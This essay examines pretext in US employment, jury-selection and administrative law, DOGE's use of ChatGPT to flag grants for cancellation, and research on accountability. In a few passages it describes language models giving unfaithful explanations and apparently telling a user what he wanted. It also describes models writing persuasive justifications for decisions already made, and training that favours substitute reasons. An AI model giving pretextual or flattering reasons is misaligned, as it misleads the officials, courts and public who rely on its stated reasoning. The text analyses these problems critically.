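The person who makes the decision may also have an honest reason that comes from somebody else's bias. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist, and his supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other reported that he had violated it. The head of human resources, who had nothing against reservists, relied on the report, looked at his file and fired him. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts from an unlawful motive, intends the act to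 lead to the dismissal, and the act is a sufficiently direct cause of it. Lawyers call this "cat's paw" liability, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. Even if the decision-maker investigated, the employer can still be liable unless the dismissal rested on grounds unrelated to the biased report.

A manager who approves a language model's recommendation is in much the same position as that head of human resources, or as a local officer acting on a tip. The legal rule depends on a supervisor who intends harm, so it would not carry over exactly, but the method of tracing a decision back through the advice still applies.

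Most federal appeals courts apply some form of the honest-belief rule, under which an employer's reason is not a pretext merely because it is mistaken. In *Kariotis v. Navistar* (1997), a company had an employee filmed while she was on leave after knee surgery, concluded that she was faking, and fired her without speaking to her or her doctor. The Seventh Circuit ruled for the company because she had not shown that it did not believe its own accusation. The Sixth Circuit is stricter and expects the employer to have relied on specific facts it had at the time.

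The honest-belief rule makes sense if the issue is the employer's motive. A manager who fires someone for a theft that never happened, but who believes it did, has given the real reason. The rule's weakness is that outsiders can rarely prove an employer didn't believe the accusation, and an employer that investigates very little may find it easier to keep believing it.

### The signs that courts accept

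Since nobody can observe a motive, courts infer it from the surrounding circumstances. Five kinds of evidence come up again and again:

- The employer changes its explanation. The sheriff and the sergeant who prepared the paperwork first insisted that Ismael had been on duty during the trips, and the sergeant later testified that he was probably off duty. Romero (2026), in *Appeals court revives race bias claims over lopsided drug test response*, describes an employer that told two different stories about why it had ordered a drug test.
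- Comparable employees, whom lawyers call comparators, get better treatment. Former colleagues of Ismael swore that they had often made personal detours in patrol cars, that supervisors knew, and that nobody had ever punished them. The sheriff said he had disciplined other officers for this but could not identify one.
- The employer departs from its own procedure. Ismael's superiors wrote the termination report before anyone had interviewed him or told him of an investigation, contrary to the office's rules.
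- The timing is suspicious. Ismael lost his job eight days after complaining. Human Resources Director's *Appeals court revives retaliation claim over employer's accelerated removal timing* (2026) covers an employer that won most of its case until its own removal letter reopened one claim.
- Statistics reveal a pattern. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a trucking company had 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom eight were Black, and it had hired all eight after the lawsuit began.

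Each sign can have an innocent explanation. People correct honest mistakes, and busy offices skip steps. In the Fifth Circuit's *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026), Brandon Holloway said his employer fired him soon after he complained of racial discrimination. But an audit had found a second breach of the purchasing rules at about the same time, and he had already admitted charging roughly $215 of personal spending to a company card. The judges held that timing alone was not enough. That seems right, because both possible causes arose within the same few weeks, so the timing can't show which one led to the firing.

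Comparators come closest to the counterfactual test, since they show what the employer did when the suspected factor was absent. But it is hard to decide who is comparable. The officers in Ismael's case had used patrol cars to pick up food, go to the gym or collect their children, and the district court rejected them as too different from a deputy looking for another job. That distinction has some merit, because a sheriff might tolerate a trip to the gym and still resent a deputy's job-hunting in a county car, which would be a lawful motive. But if judges insist on near-identical cases, most employees will have no comparators. Tjoflat left the weight of such evidence to a jury.

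He also objected to examining each piece of evidence by itself. Three days after the complaint, the sergeant had written to the other sheriff's office that Ismael's disciplinary record was "ok…thus far". The sheriff had been friends with the lieutenant for more than 25 years. A colonel said an anonymous call had revealed the first trip, but phone records showed no sign of it. None of this evidence contradicts the claim that Ismael used the car, so a court looking only for contradictions would disregard it. The Eleventh Circuit instead asks whether all the evidence together forms a "convincing mosaic" from which a jury could infer retaliation.

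Judges have also devised inferences that favour employers. Under the same-actor inference, they assume that a manager who hired someone is unlikely to have fired that person out of prejudice soon afterwards. Under another, they assume that people don't discriminate against members of their own group. Corbett accepts that such facts are sometimes revealing but argues that nothing in Title VII justifies turning them into rules. The same-actor inference looks especially weak in a retaliation case, because the motive may not have existed when the manager hired the employee.

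### What experiments add

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, showed how a biased choice can look reasonable in every individual case. They asked male students to choose between a man and a woman for a construction job. In some files the man had more education and the woman had more experience, and in others this was reversed. The students tended to prefer the man either way, and they gave more weight to whichever credential he had.

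Anyone reading a single decision would find a sensible explanation, because education and experience both matter and nobody can prove that one should count for more. The bias appears only when the researchers compare participants who saw different versions of the files. As in the stocking study, the comparison doesn't identify which participants were biased. The paper's six studies also covered university admissions and race, and in some situations participants favoured a group other than their own, so the pattern doesn't depend on men preferring men.

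Norton and his colleagues suggest that people use such criteria to appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others. If so, the honest-belief rule protects some biased decisions. An evaluator can sincerely believe that education is what matters, but have formed that belief because the man had more of it. Questioning the evaluator under oath would not uncover this, because it would be motivated reasoning rather than concealment. One remedy is to require employers to set the weight of each credential before they see the candidates. Another is to examine many decisions together, as researchers do when they look for unstated factors in language models' decisions.

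Courts also test for pretext in jury selection. Each side in an American trial can use a limited number of peremptory strikes to remove potential jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from making these strikes because of race, and courts enforce the ban in three steps that resemble *McDonnell Douglas*. The defence makes a prima facie showing of discrimination, the prosecutor gives a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether that reason is a pretext. The second step is again very easy to satisfy. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), the Court held that the prosecutor's reason need not even be plausible at that step, and accepted a juror's long hair and beard as a race-neutral reason.

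Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, asked college students, law students and practising lawyers to play a prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant, with one strike left to use on one of two potential jurors. Each juror had a feature that might worry a prosecutor, such as having written about police misconduct, and the researchers varied which of the two was Black. Participants were more likely to strike the same juror when he was Black, but they rarely mentioned race in their explanations and cited his neutral feature instead. The exercise was on paper and had no professional consequences, so it can't show how often real prosecutors do this. But it shows that a prosecutor with a biased preference will usually have a neutral reason available, so the reason itself is poor evidence about whether race played a part.

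A judge who stops after hearing the neutral reason has learned very little. This happened at the Mississippi murder trial behind the Supreme Court's *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026). The prosecutor struck four of the five Black potential jurors. The reasons were that one had come back to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers with convictions for violent crimes, and the fourth was, like the defendant, a young unmarried father. The judge ruled each reason race-neutral and moved on. The defence wanted to argue that the prosecutor had kept white jurors in similar circumstances, but the judge twice cut the lawyer off. A jury of 11 white people and one Black person, in a county that was about 40% Black, sentenced Terry Pitchford to death.

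In May 2026 the justices ruled 5–4 for Pitchford because no court had completed the third step. They did not decide whether the prosecutor's reasons were pretexts, which will be hard to settle more than 20 years after the trial.

### The dispute over the framework

Judges now disagree about whether *McDonnell Douglas* helps or hinders them in finding an employer's real reason. A case on a narrower question intensified the debate. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who worked for the Ohio Department of Youth Services, lost a promotion to a lesbian candidate and then lost her post to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was unusual in discriminating against a majority. On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down that extra requirement (FindLaw, 2025). Employees of every group now face the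 same first step, which the justices described as "not onerous".

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, agreed with the decision but criticised the whole framework. He argued that judges had invented it without any basis in Title VII, and that it requires too much of employees before trial, when they should only have to show a real factual dispute for a jury to resolve. He also argued that it misses cases the statute expressly covers. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 so that an employee can win by proving that race or another protected trait was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the decision. An employee who must show that the employer's stated reason was not the true one may lose if the employer acted on both that reason and a protected trait.

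The 1991 amendment also covers decisions that had two sufficient reasons, such as when a manager would have fired an employee for lateness alone and also for her religion alone. The employee can win, but the employer can avoid paying damages by proving that it would have fired her even without considering her religion.

Thomas had made a similar argument a few months earlier, when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, the case of a dismissed fire chief. He quoted an earlier opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now also a justice, on the "enormous confusion" the doctrine had caused in the lower courts. The Court has continued to decline such cases. On 8 December 2025 it refused one about having to prove pretext, according to SCOTUSblog's *Huber v. Westar Foods, Inc*. On 12 January 2026 it turned away a former medical school dean, Gurrieri (2026) reported in *High Court Turns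 Down Chance To Review McDonnell Douglas*. This time no justice dissented, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026). Mealey's *High Court Won't Review Workers' Challenge To Racial Bias Claims Dismissal* (2026) records another refusal in May. A refusal sets no precedent, so the appeals courts remain free to differ.

The Eleventh Circuit held in Ismael's case that an employee's failure to disprove the employer's reason can't by itself end the case. It is uncertain how much this will change, because Judge Tjoflat could cite only one decision, an unpublished one from 2023, in which his court had found enough evidence of discrimination after the employee failed to show pretext. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit refused Holloway's request to abandon the *McDonnell Douglas* framework because its own precedents bound it. Two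 of the three judges added in a concurrence that those precedents are wrong and that they would welcome a chance to revisit them. Judge Ho noted in the concurrence that more than 57,000 court opinions had cited *McDonnell Douglas* by 2019.

The case for keeping the framework rests mostly on its early steps. An employee seldom has direct evidence of a motive, and the presumption forces the employer, which has the records, to commit to an explanation the employee can test. Tjoflat compares this to an old rule in accident law, under which a person hurt in a kind of accident that usually results from carelessness can require the other side to explain what happened. Corbett, who on balance favours abandoning the framework, thinks some of Thomas's objections are overstated. Thomas emphasises that the Supreme Court designed it for trials without juries, but a judge also decides alone whether a case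 should go to trial, and the justices have let courts use the framework for that purpose for decades.

Critics of the framework object to its last step, which requires employees to attack the employer's stated reason. This keeps attention on whether that reason is false, but the legal question is whether an unlawful motive made a difference. Lawyers also have to sort their evidence into the framework's categories, and judges may ignore evidence that doesn't fit. Corbett expects that without the framework, fewer cases would end before trial and more would settle, mostly to employees' benefit. Employees would gain less in retaliation and age cases, where they must still show that the employer would have decided differently without the unlawful motive. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) points out that Congress could also write the test into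 law, limit it or abolish it.

These arguments are compatible. A court can make the employer give a reason and then consider all the evidence about motive, without requiring proof that the reason is false before allowing a trial. The Eleventh Circuit now requires roughly this, and it seems the better rule, because a true reason may be only part of the explanation.

An employee needs evidence under any rule, however. Holloway said colleagues of other races got better treatment, but he had not requested any records about them, and he testified that all his evidence came from how he and other people felt. Both judges who called the framework wrong still voted against him.

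## Why administrative law rejects reasons composed after the decision

An American employer can't defend a dismissal with misconduct it discovered afterwards. Federal agencies face a stricter rule, because a court judges an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. If those reasons fail, the court normally sends the decision back to the agency, even when the agency's lawyers have since thought of a reason that would have been enough.

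### One order, two sets of reasons

The rule comes from a dispute over shares in a utility holding company. The company's managers, including the Chenery family, bought preferred stock in it while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the reorganisation, refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company as other holders could because, it said, courts had long treated such purchases as a breach of managers' duties. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle. The SEC's lawyers argued that the commission's experience of reorganisations justified the order anyway. That might have been a good reason, but the SEC had not relied on it when it made the order, so the Court would not uphold the order on that ground.

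The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time citing its experience and the purposes of the statute. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the order. Justice Jackson complained in dissent that the Court was approving the same order it had recently rejected.

The best case for the first ruling is that it kept the decision with the SEC, where Congress had placed it. If judges upheld an order for a reason that a lawyer thought of in court, they would be making the SEC's decision for it, and the commissioners might have decided differently if they had considered the matter properly. *Chenery* governs who must give a reason and when, but it doesn't require the reason to be the real one. When the commissioners wrote their second explanation, they already knew which result they had favoured, and the Court accepted the explanation because it came with a new decision.

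### What courts read, and when they look further

To apply the rule, a court needs the administrative record, the material that the decision-makers considered. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a motorway through a park in Memphis. Federal law prohibited such a route if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, approved the route without explaining why no alternative met that standard, and the government gave the court affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court dismissed these as post hoc rationalisations and told the lower court to review what Volpe had in front of him when he decided.

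Judges usually avoid questioning officials about their thinking. *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* (Murray, 2020) traces this reluctance to 1907, when Justice Holmes objected to cross-examining members of a state tax board about the workings of their minds. *Overton Park* allows exceptions, and a court may have to ask officials for an explanation if they left none. If they wrote one at the time, challengers must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning them. An agency that files a tidy explanation therefore gains some protection from questions about whether that explanation is true.

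In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court explained what an agency's reasons must contain. The federal car safety agency had cancelled a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars. It reasoned that carmakers would mostly fit belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives. But it had not considered requiring airbags. Lawyers defending the cancellation offered arguments against airbags, and the justices refused to accept them because the agency had not made them when it cancelled the rule. The Court held that a decision is "arbitrary and capricious", and therefore unlawful under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

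In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the head of the agency supplied the reasons added after the decision. In 2017 the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, decided to end DACA, which protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. She said the programme was illegal. After a judge found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo that added policy reasons. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Nielsen could either explain Duke's reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons. Because she had chosen to defend the old decision, she could not add new reasons for it. Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule exists to stop lawyers inventing reasons in court, whereas Nielsen had the authority to decide. He had a point, but if an agency could keep adding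 reasons during a lawsuit, its opponents would not know which explanation they had to answer.

Sending a decision back to the agency sometimes only delays it, as with the SEC, but in other cases the outcome changed. No motorway ever went through Overton Park, the government issued a new rule on automatic belts and airbags in 1984, and DACA outlasted the administration that tried to end it. The court rulings contributed to these outcomes, but so did politics and the passage of time.

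### The census question

The *Chenery* line of cases deals with agencies that gave their reasons after the decision or not at all. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a reason even though it was on file before the official decision.

Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, was responsible for the 2020 census. According to Murray, almost every census from 1820 to 1950 asked all households about citizenship, but the Census Bureau had long resisted reviving the question because it feared that fewer people would reply. Ross wanted to bring the question back from the time he took office in 2017. His policy director did not know why, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department to request citizenship data, but failed. Commerce staff also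 suggested asking the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers, who showed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the attorney general.

In December 2017 the Justice Department sent a letter asking for the question. The department said the data would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in elections. Ross cited that request when he announced in March 2018 that he would add the question.

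States, cities and campaign groups sued, and the emails and testimony that emerged revealed this sequence, as well as that the Census Bureau had offered another way to get the data and Justice Department officials had declined to meet to discuss it. People who need data are usually interested in a better source, so the refusal suggests that the officials cared more about the question than about the data.

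The Court ruled five to four on 27 June 2019, as SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* records. Chief Justice Roberts found that Ross could lawfully ask about citizenship and had weighed the evidence reasonably. But he wrote that the voting-rights explanation, the only one Ross had given, "seems to have been contrived". Ross had presented himself as responding to a routine request, but his department "went to great lengths to elicit the request", according to a passage quoted in Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees With Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added*. Roberts accepted that agencies often have unstated reasons, including political ones, alongside those they give, but he rejected a sole stated reason that did not explain the decision. He wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions" that courts and the public can scrutinise,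 as Totenberg and Wang report in *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*.

Ross was free to try again, but the government had told the justices it had to finalise the form by the end of that month, SCOTUSblog reported. It gave up in July, and the 2020 form did not include the question.

The Court never established Ross's real reason. It had blocked lawyers from questioning Ross under oath, and the trial judge then found too little evidence of a discriminatory purpose. Melvin Hicks also disproved his employer's explanation without proving racial bias, and he lost. Ross's opponents won because an agency, unlike most employers, has a legal duty to explain its decisions, and a false explanation doesn't fulfil it.

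### Whether an adequate reason should be enough

Murray thinks the census ruling was wrong, and that courts should uphold an agency's decision if its stated reason is adequate, whether or not the agency believed it. If the Federal Communications Commission banned shirtless men from television and gave sensible reasons about harm to children, Murray would let the ban stand even if the commission mainly wanted to please the president. Courts already ignore pretext in traffic stops under *Whren*, and they don't ask whether Congress believed its reasons for a law. Murray thinks requiring reasons is still useful, because officials who must write them down are more likely to weigh the pros and cons.

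Murray's best objection is that the census ruling is too narrow to prevent deception. It applies only when an agency's sole reason is contrived, so an agency can avoid the ruling by adding a reason its officials believe, even if that was not why they made the decision. Murray would instead treat pretext as courts do in employment cases, as evidence that the agency acted for a forbidden reason such as race. Pretext could help challengers obtain documents and testimony but would not invalidate a decision by itself.

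Thorlin (2021), in *Can Agencies Lie?*, defends the ruling but concedes that presidents take office with policies already chosen, which their agencies then have to justify, and that an agency of many people has no single intention. Before 2019, courts tacitly allowed agencies to lie about their reasons. In 1985 an appeals court even upheld a rule while remarking that part of the supporting analysis seemed to come from someone with "not the slightest idea what he was talking about". Thorlin argues that Congress gives agencies power because of their supposed expertise, and that an agency that lies about why it acted undermines the basis for that power. Under Thorlin's proposal, challengers who make an initial showing of bad faith would get access to more evidence, and a court would strike down a decision that had a pretextual explanation. If the agency then reissued the same rule, the court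 would examine it more strictly than usual, which would partly answer Jackson's complaint from 1947.

Thorlin's argument is stronger. Writing out reasons improves a decision only if officials do it while they are still deciding, and Ross's staff were looking for a reason to support a choice he had already made. Murray is right that the rule is easy to evade, but that supports widening it as much as abolishing it. Because nobody had proved a forbidden motive, Murray's alternative would also have let the citizenship question stand and left the public with a false account of why the government was asking it.

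### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in the resulting lawsuits, describes how officials chose which grants to cancel.

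President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had rated the agency's grants for such connections. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting unit, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as unconnected. He gave ChatGPT short grant descriptions with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

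ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition, for an edition of ancient Roman laws, and for old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity. McMahon suspects ChatGPT inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it. That is plausible, but the words "at all" may explain the answers just as well, since almost any humanities project relates to diversity somehow. ChatGPT sometimes answered no, such as for a programme in which veterans in West Texas would discuss books about war, but it answered yes for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences.

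Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the spreadsheet to the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants whose rationales showed no DEI connection, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then sent termination letters under McDonald's name. The letters gave different reasons, mainly that the grants no longer matched the agency's priorities and that the agency was redirecting money to the president's agenda. They mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT.

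The government at first gave the court 27 documents as the whole administrative record. They included nothing about how anyone had selected the grants. McMahon, citing the census case, ordered the government to produce the rest. It then turned over about 3,700 more documents, and the use of ChatGPT became known.

The government then argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination between viewpoints. McMahon paraphrased this as "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and rejected it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. Fox had also defended the answers under oath, agreeing that a documentary about the 1873 Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana, was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race".

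On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She permanently barred the government from enforcing them, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, because recent Supreme Court orders had left unclear whether her court could hear them. Her ruling therefore does not apply *Chenery*, although it depended on documents she obtained by enforcing the rules about the record.

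McMahon found that officials had cancelled 1,057 grants because of DEI alone, but other figures in her opinion suggest that the DEI label often made little difference. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 awarded under President Biden survived. If these counts cover the same set of grants, about 460 lacked the label, and DOGE cancelled roughly nine in ten of those too. McMahon explains that officials also counted it against a grant that the Biden administration had awarded it. For many grants either factor was probably enough, so a simple counterfactual test would not detect the influence of either. This overlap made no legal difference, since she held both grounds unconstitutional. But a museum director who concluded from the "DEI Rationale" that rewording the application would have saved the grant would probably have been wrong.

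The generated reasons were still excellent evidence of what DOGE was trying to do. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, calls the exchange with ChatGPT a "smoking gun" of a kind extremely rare in constitutional cases. Fox had typed the forbidden criterion into the prompt and kept the answers. If he had asked ChatGPT for the best case against each grant on grounds of cost or scholarly merit, it could have written that too, and the spreadsheet would have looked much more legitimate.

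### A full record on the day of the decision

A court can check dates to catch an affidavit written for a lawsuit or a memo written months late. It has more trouble with a false reason that officials file before they announce a decision. The Justice Department's letter about the census was dated three months before the official decision. It counted as contrived only because emails and testimony showed that Ross had made up his mind before his staff looked for a reason. That evidence existed because the search took months and involved several departments.

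With a language model, one official can produce a justification in minutes without asking another agency for help. The model can draft what judges look for under *State Farm*, including an analysis of the evidence, a discussion of alternatives and replies to objections. All of it can be on file when the secretary signs. Because the explanation then dates from the time of the decision, challengers need strong evidence of bad faith before a court will let them question the officials.

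Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* describes a DOGE proposal to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each generated proposal, and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. Officials at the Department of Transportation reportedly planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini "in a matter of minutes or even seconds". The expected surge in repeals had not happened when Ascher and Lewis wrote, and DOGE's former general counsel has said that human lawyers and policy experts still have to do substantial work.

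Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency breaks the law if it approves AI-written text after a token review, even if the text is ready in time for the decision. The Administrative Procedure Act requires officials to consider the relevant material, and 12 minutes is too short for that. A court could also find that the agency's reason was "contrived" to support a conclusion it had already reached. The agency must also explain why it trusts the model, as agencies already must when they rely on mathematical models. To do so, it would have to disclose how it wrote the prompts and checked the output.

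This is a sound reading of the law, but its practical force depends partly on models making mistakes. Ascher and Lewis expect generated rules to be vulnerable because models invent facts, lose track of long documents and accept the user's assumptions. Better models make fewer errors that a judge could spot, and a model that readily agrees with its user may write a more persuasive defence of a decision already made. Review time is also an imperfect measure. A twelve-minute review is good evidence that nobody thought hard about a proposal, but an official could spend two days polishing a justification for a decision the secretary made months before.

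Another problem arises when the model makes the choice itself. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* compares a model's unfaithful explanation of its recommendation to pretext. An official could then pass on a false reason in good faith, like the human resources manager who relied on a biased supervisor's report. The article says courts deal with people's hidden motives by policing procedure, but doubts that this will work for AI. Courts tolerate human imperfection because they can't avoid it, whereas an agency can choose not to use a model. Officials also swear an oath and have legal protection if they report wrongdoing. Neither safeguard applies to software, but both still apply to the officials who use it, and they may be the only people who know what they asked it to do.

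Prompts and discarded drafts therefore belong in the administrative record. McMahon's ruling supports this, since she faulted the government's first 27 documents for omitting the use of generative AI. A prompt asking for reasons to repeal a rule, dated before anyone had studied the rule, would be evidence much like the policy director's search for "the best rationale". But careful officials could keep their motives out of the prompt, or make the decision in conversation before using the AI.

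A court could also have an expert give the same model the same documents and ask it to justify the opposite decision. If the result is as convincing as the agency's justification, neither is good evidence of why the agency decided as it did, and the judge would need testimony from the officials who asked the model to justify only one decision.

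## How judging only outcomes and stated reasons rewards substitute reasons

Police officers, employers and officials have an incentive to hide a motive if a reviewer would object to it and probably won't discover it. *Outcome-based accountability* strengthens that incentive. It means judging a decision and whether its stated reason is acceptable, without examining how someone reached the decision. A judge who applies *Whren* to a traffic stop does this. *Process-based accountability* means judging how someone reached the decision, as the courts did when they read the emails about the census question.

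### When a substitute reason pays

Suppose a manager wants to give a job to her nephew because he is family. A panel reviews the choice. It dislikes favouritism but sometimes lets it pass. The manager can admit the family tie, or she can claim that her nephew has the best experience. Which pays better depends on five quantities:

- B is what the decision is worth to her if it stands.
- t is the probability that the panel accepts the real reason.
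- s is the probability that the panel accepts the substitute.
- d is the probability that someone exposes the substitute, which overturns the decision.
- F is the penalty for getting caught.

Admitting the family tie is worth tB on average. The substitute pays better when

(1 − d)sB − dF > tB.

If B = 100, s = 0.95, t = 0.40 and F = 200, honesty is worth 40 and the substitute is worth 95 − 295d. The manager therefore does better by lying as long as d, the share of such lies that are detected, is below 55/295, or about 19%.

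If nobody investigates, d is zero and the size of the penalty makes no difference. The substitute reason is worth giving until d reaches 58% if there is no penalty. Penalties can be very small in practice. The jury in the Schott case awarded him $76, and a federal agency whose reason fails in court can often decide again and give a new reason.

Demanding better explanations may not help. Suppose the panel becomes stricter and accepts the substitute 85% of the time and the family tie only 20%. The threshold rises to about 23%, because the stricter standard hurts the honest manager more. If the panel instead became more tolerant and accepted family ties 70% of the time, the threshold would fall to about 8%. Such tolerance might be sensible for an awkward but harmless motive, but not for racial bias.

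The manager can also choose without considering who is related to her. Suppose she then picks another candidate, whose appointment is worth 60 to her, and the panel accepts her honest reason 95% of the time. This option is worth 57 to her on average.

| Chance of exposure | Admit the family tie | Give the substitute | Ignore the family tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 95 | 57 |
| 10% | 40 | 66 | 57 |
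| 15% | 40 | 51 | 57 |
| 20% | 40 | 36 | 57 |

Ignoring the family tie becomes her best choice once the chance of exposure passes about 13%. Admitting it is never best with these numbers. It would be best only if the other candidate were worth less than about 42 to her, in which case she would switch directly from lying to admitting it when the chance of exposure reached 19%. Better detection may therefore help mainly by getting people to stop using the factor, rather than by getting them to admit to it.

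Whether dropping a factor that is hard to defend improves a decision depends on the factor. Gersen and Stephenson's *Over-Accountability* discusses how accountability can distort officials' choices as well as improve them. A probation officer who has sound doubts about someone, but can't explain them in terms a supervisor would accept, might drop those doubts along with any prejudices.

Nobody has to do this calculation for the incentive to work. If a company promotes managers whose decisions survive review, it will end up with more managers who give substitute reasons, including some who believe them. A penalty can't deter someone who doesn't know she is giving a substitute reason. Training can favor substitute reasons in a language model in the same way.

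### What experiments on accountability found

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on people who expect to justify themselves and concluded that this expectation produces careful, self-critical thinking only under narrow conditions. People must learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, value accuracy, and care more about how people reason than about which answer they reach. Most accountability does not work like this, Tetlock said in an interview published by Government Executive (2017). A manager who writes up a hiring decision for a panel usually meets neither of the first two conditions, because she has already chosen and knows what the panel wants to read.

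*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested those two conditions on 325 people. Participants stated their positions on four issues, including capital punishment, and listed their thoughts on each issue either before or after doing so. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their views to a liberal stranger, a conservative one, or one whose politics they didn't know. Trained coders then rated, from 1 to 7, how much participants weighed and connected different considerations in their thoughts.

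When people wrote their thoughts first, those who expected a stranger of unknown views scored 2.05 for complexity, against 1.56 for the anonymous group. When they had already taken a position, the accountable group scored lower than the anonymous group, at 1.39 against 1.64. People who knew their audience's politics shifted towards the audience's views if they had time to think first. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, the average position was about 5.5 for a liberal audience, 4.4 for a conservative one and 4.8 in the anonymous group. The listed thoughts explained only part of the shift. The differences in complexity are small, and complex thinking isn't the same as honesty, but the pattern fits the manager's situation. If she must explain herself after deciding, she will probably put her effort into defending her choice.

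Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) found something similar among professionals. Advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

Other experiments compare process and outcome accountability, but psychologists define these terms differently. Outcome accountability usually means answering for results, such as the accuracy of a forecast, and process accountability means answering for how one worked. Participants often show how they worked by justifying themselves to an evaluator, so the evaluator is judging a stated reason.

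Laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite experiments in which process accountability made people less likely to keep investing in a failing choice and improved their estimates of probabilities. But they suspect that the experiments' designs explain some of the advantage. Participants usually didn't know which methods their evaluator preferred, so thinking broadly was the safest approach, whereas employees often know and can simply present the approved method. Many participants in the process groups also expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while some in the outcome groups got only a bonus for good results.

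A much longer experiment reversed the usual finding. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They measured error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The combined forecasts of people accountable for accuracy scored 0.28, against 0.33 for people accountable for their process and 0.30 for people accountable for both. People accountable for their process did, however, share knowledge more effectively.

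Half of each process score came from activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. Neither part measured how anyone arrived at a forecast. Participants did best when their scores depended on outcomes, and worse when they depended on visible effort and well-written reasons. This supports checking results where possible, but many reviewers can't. A bank, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

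In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen had participants learn to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length. Some had to justify 20 of their 250 practice judgments, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce them. In two experiments, with 144 and 110 people, this changed neither their accuracy nor their strategy. The only difference was that they were less confident about the judgments they had to justify. This counts against Murray's argument that agencies decide better because they must write out their reasons.

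### When the paperwork separates from the work

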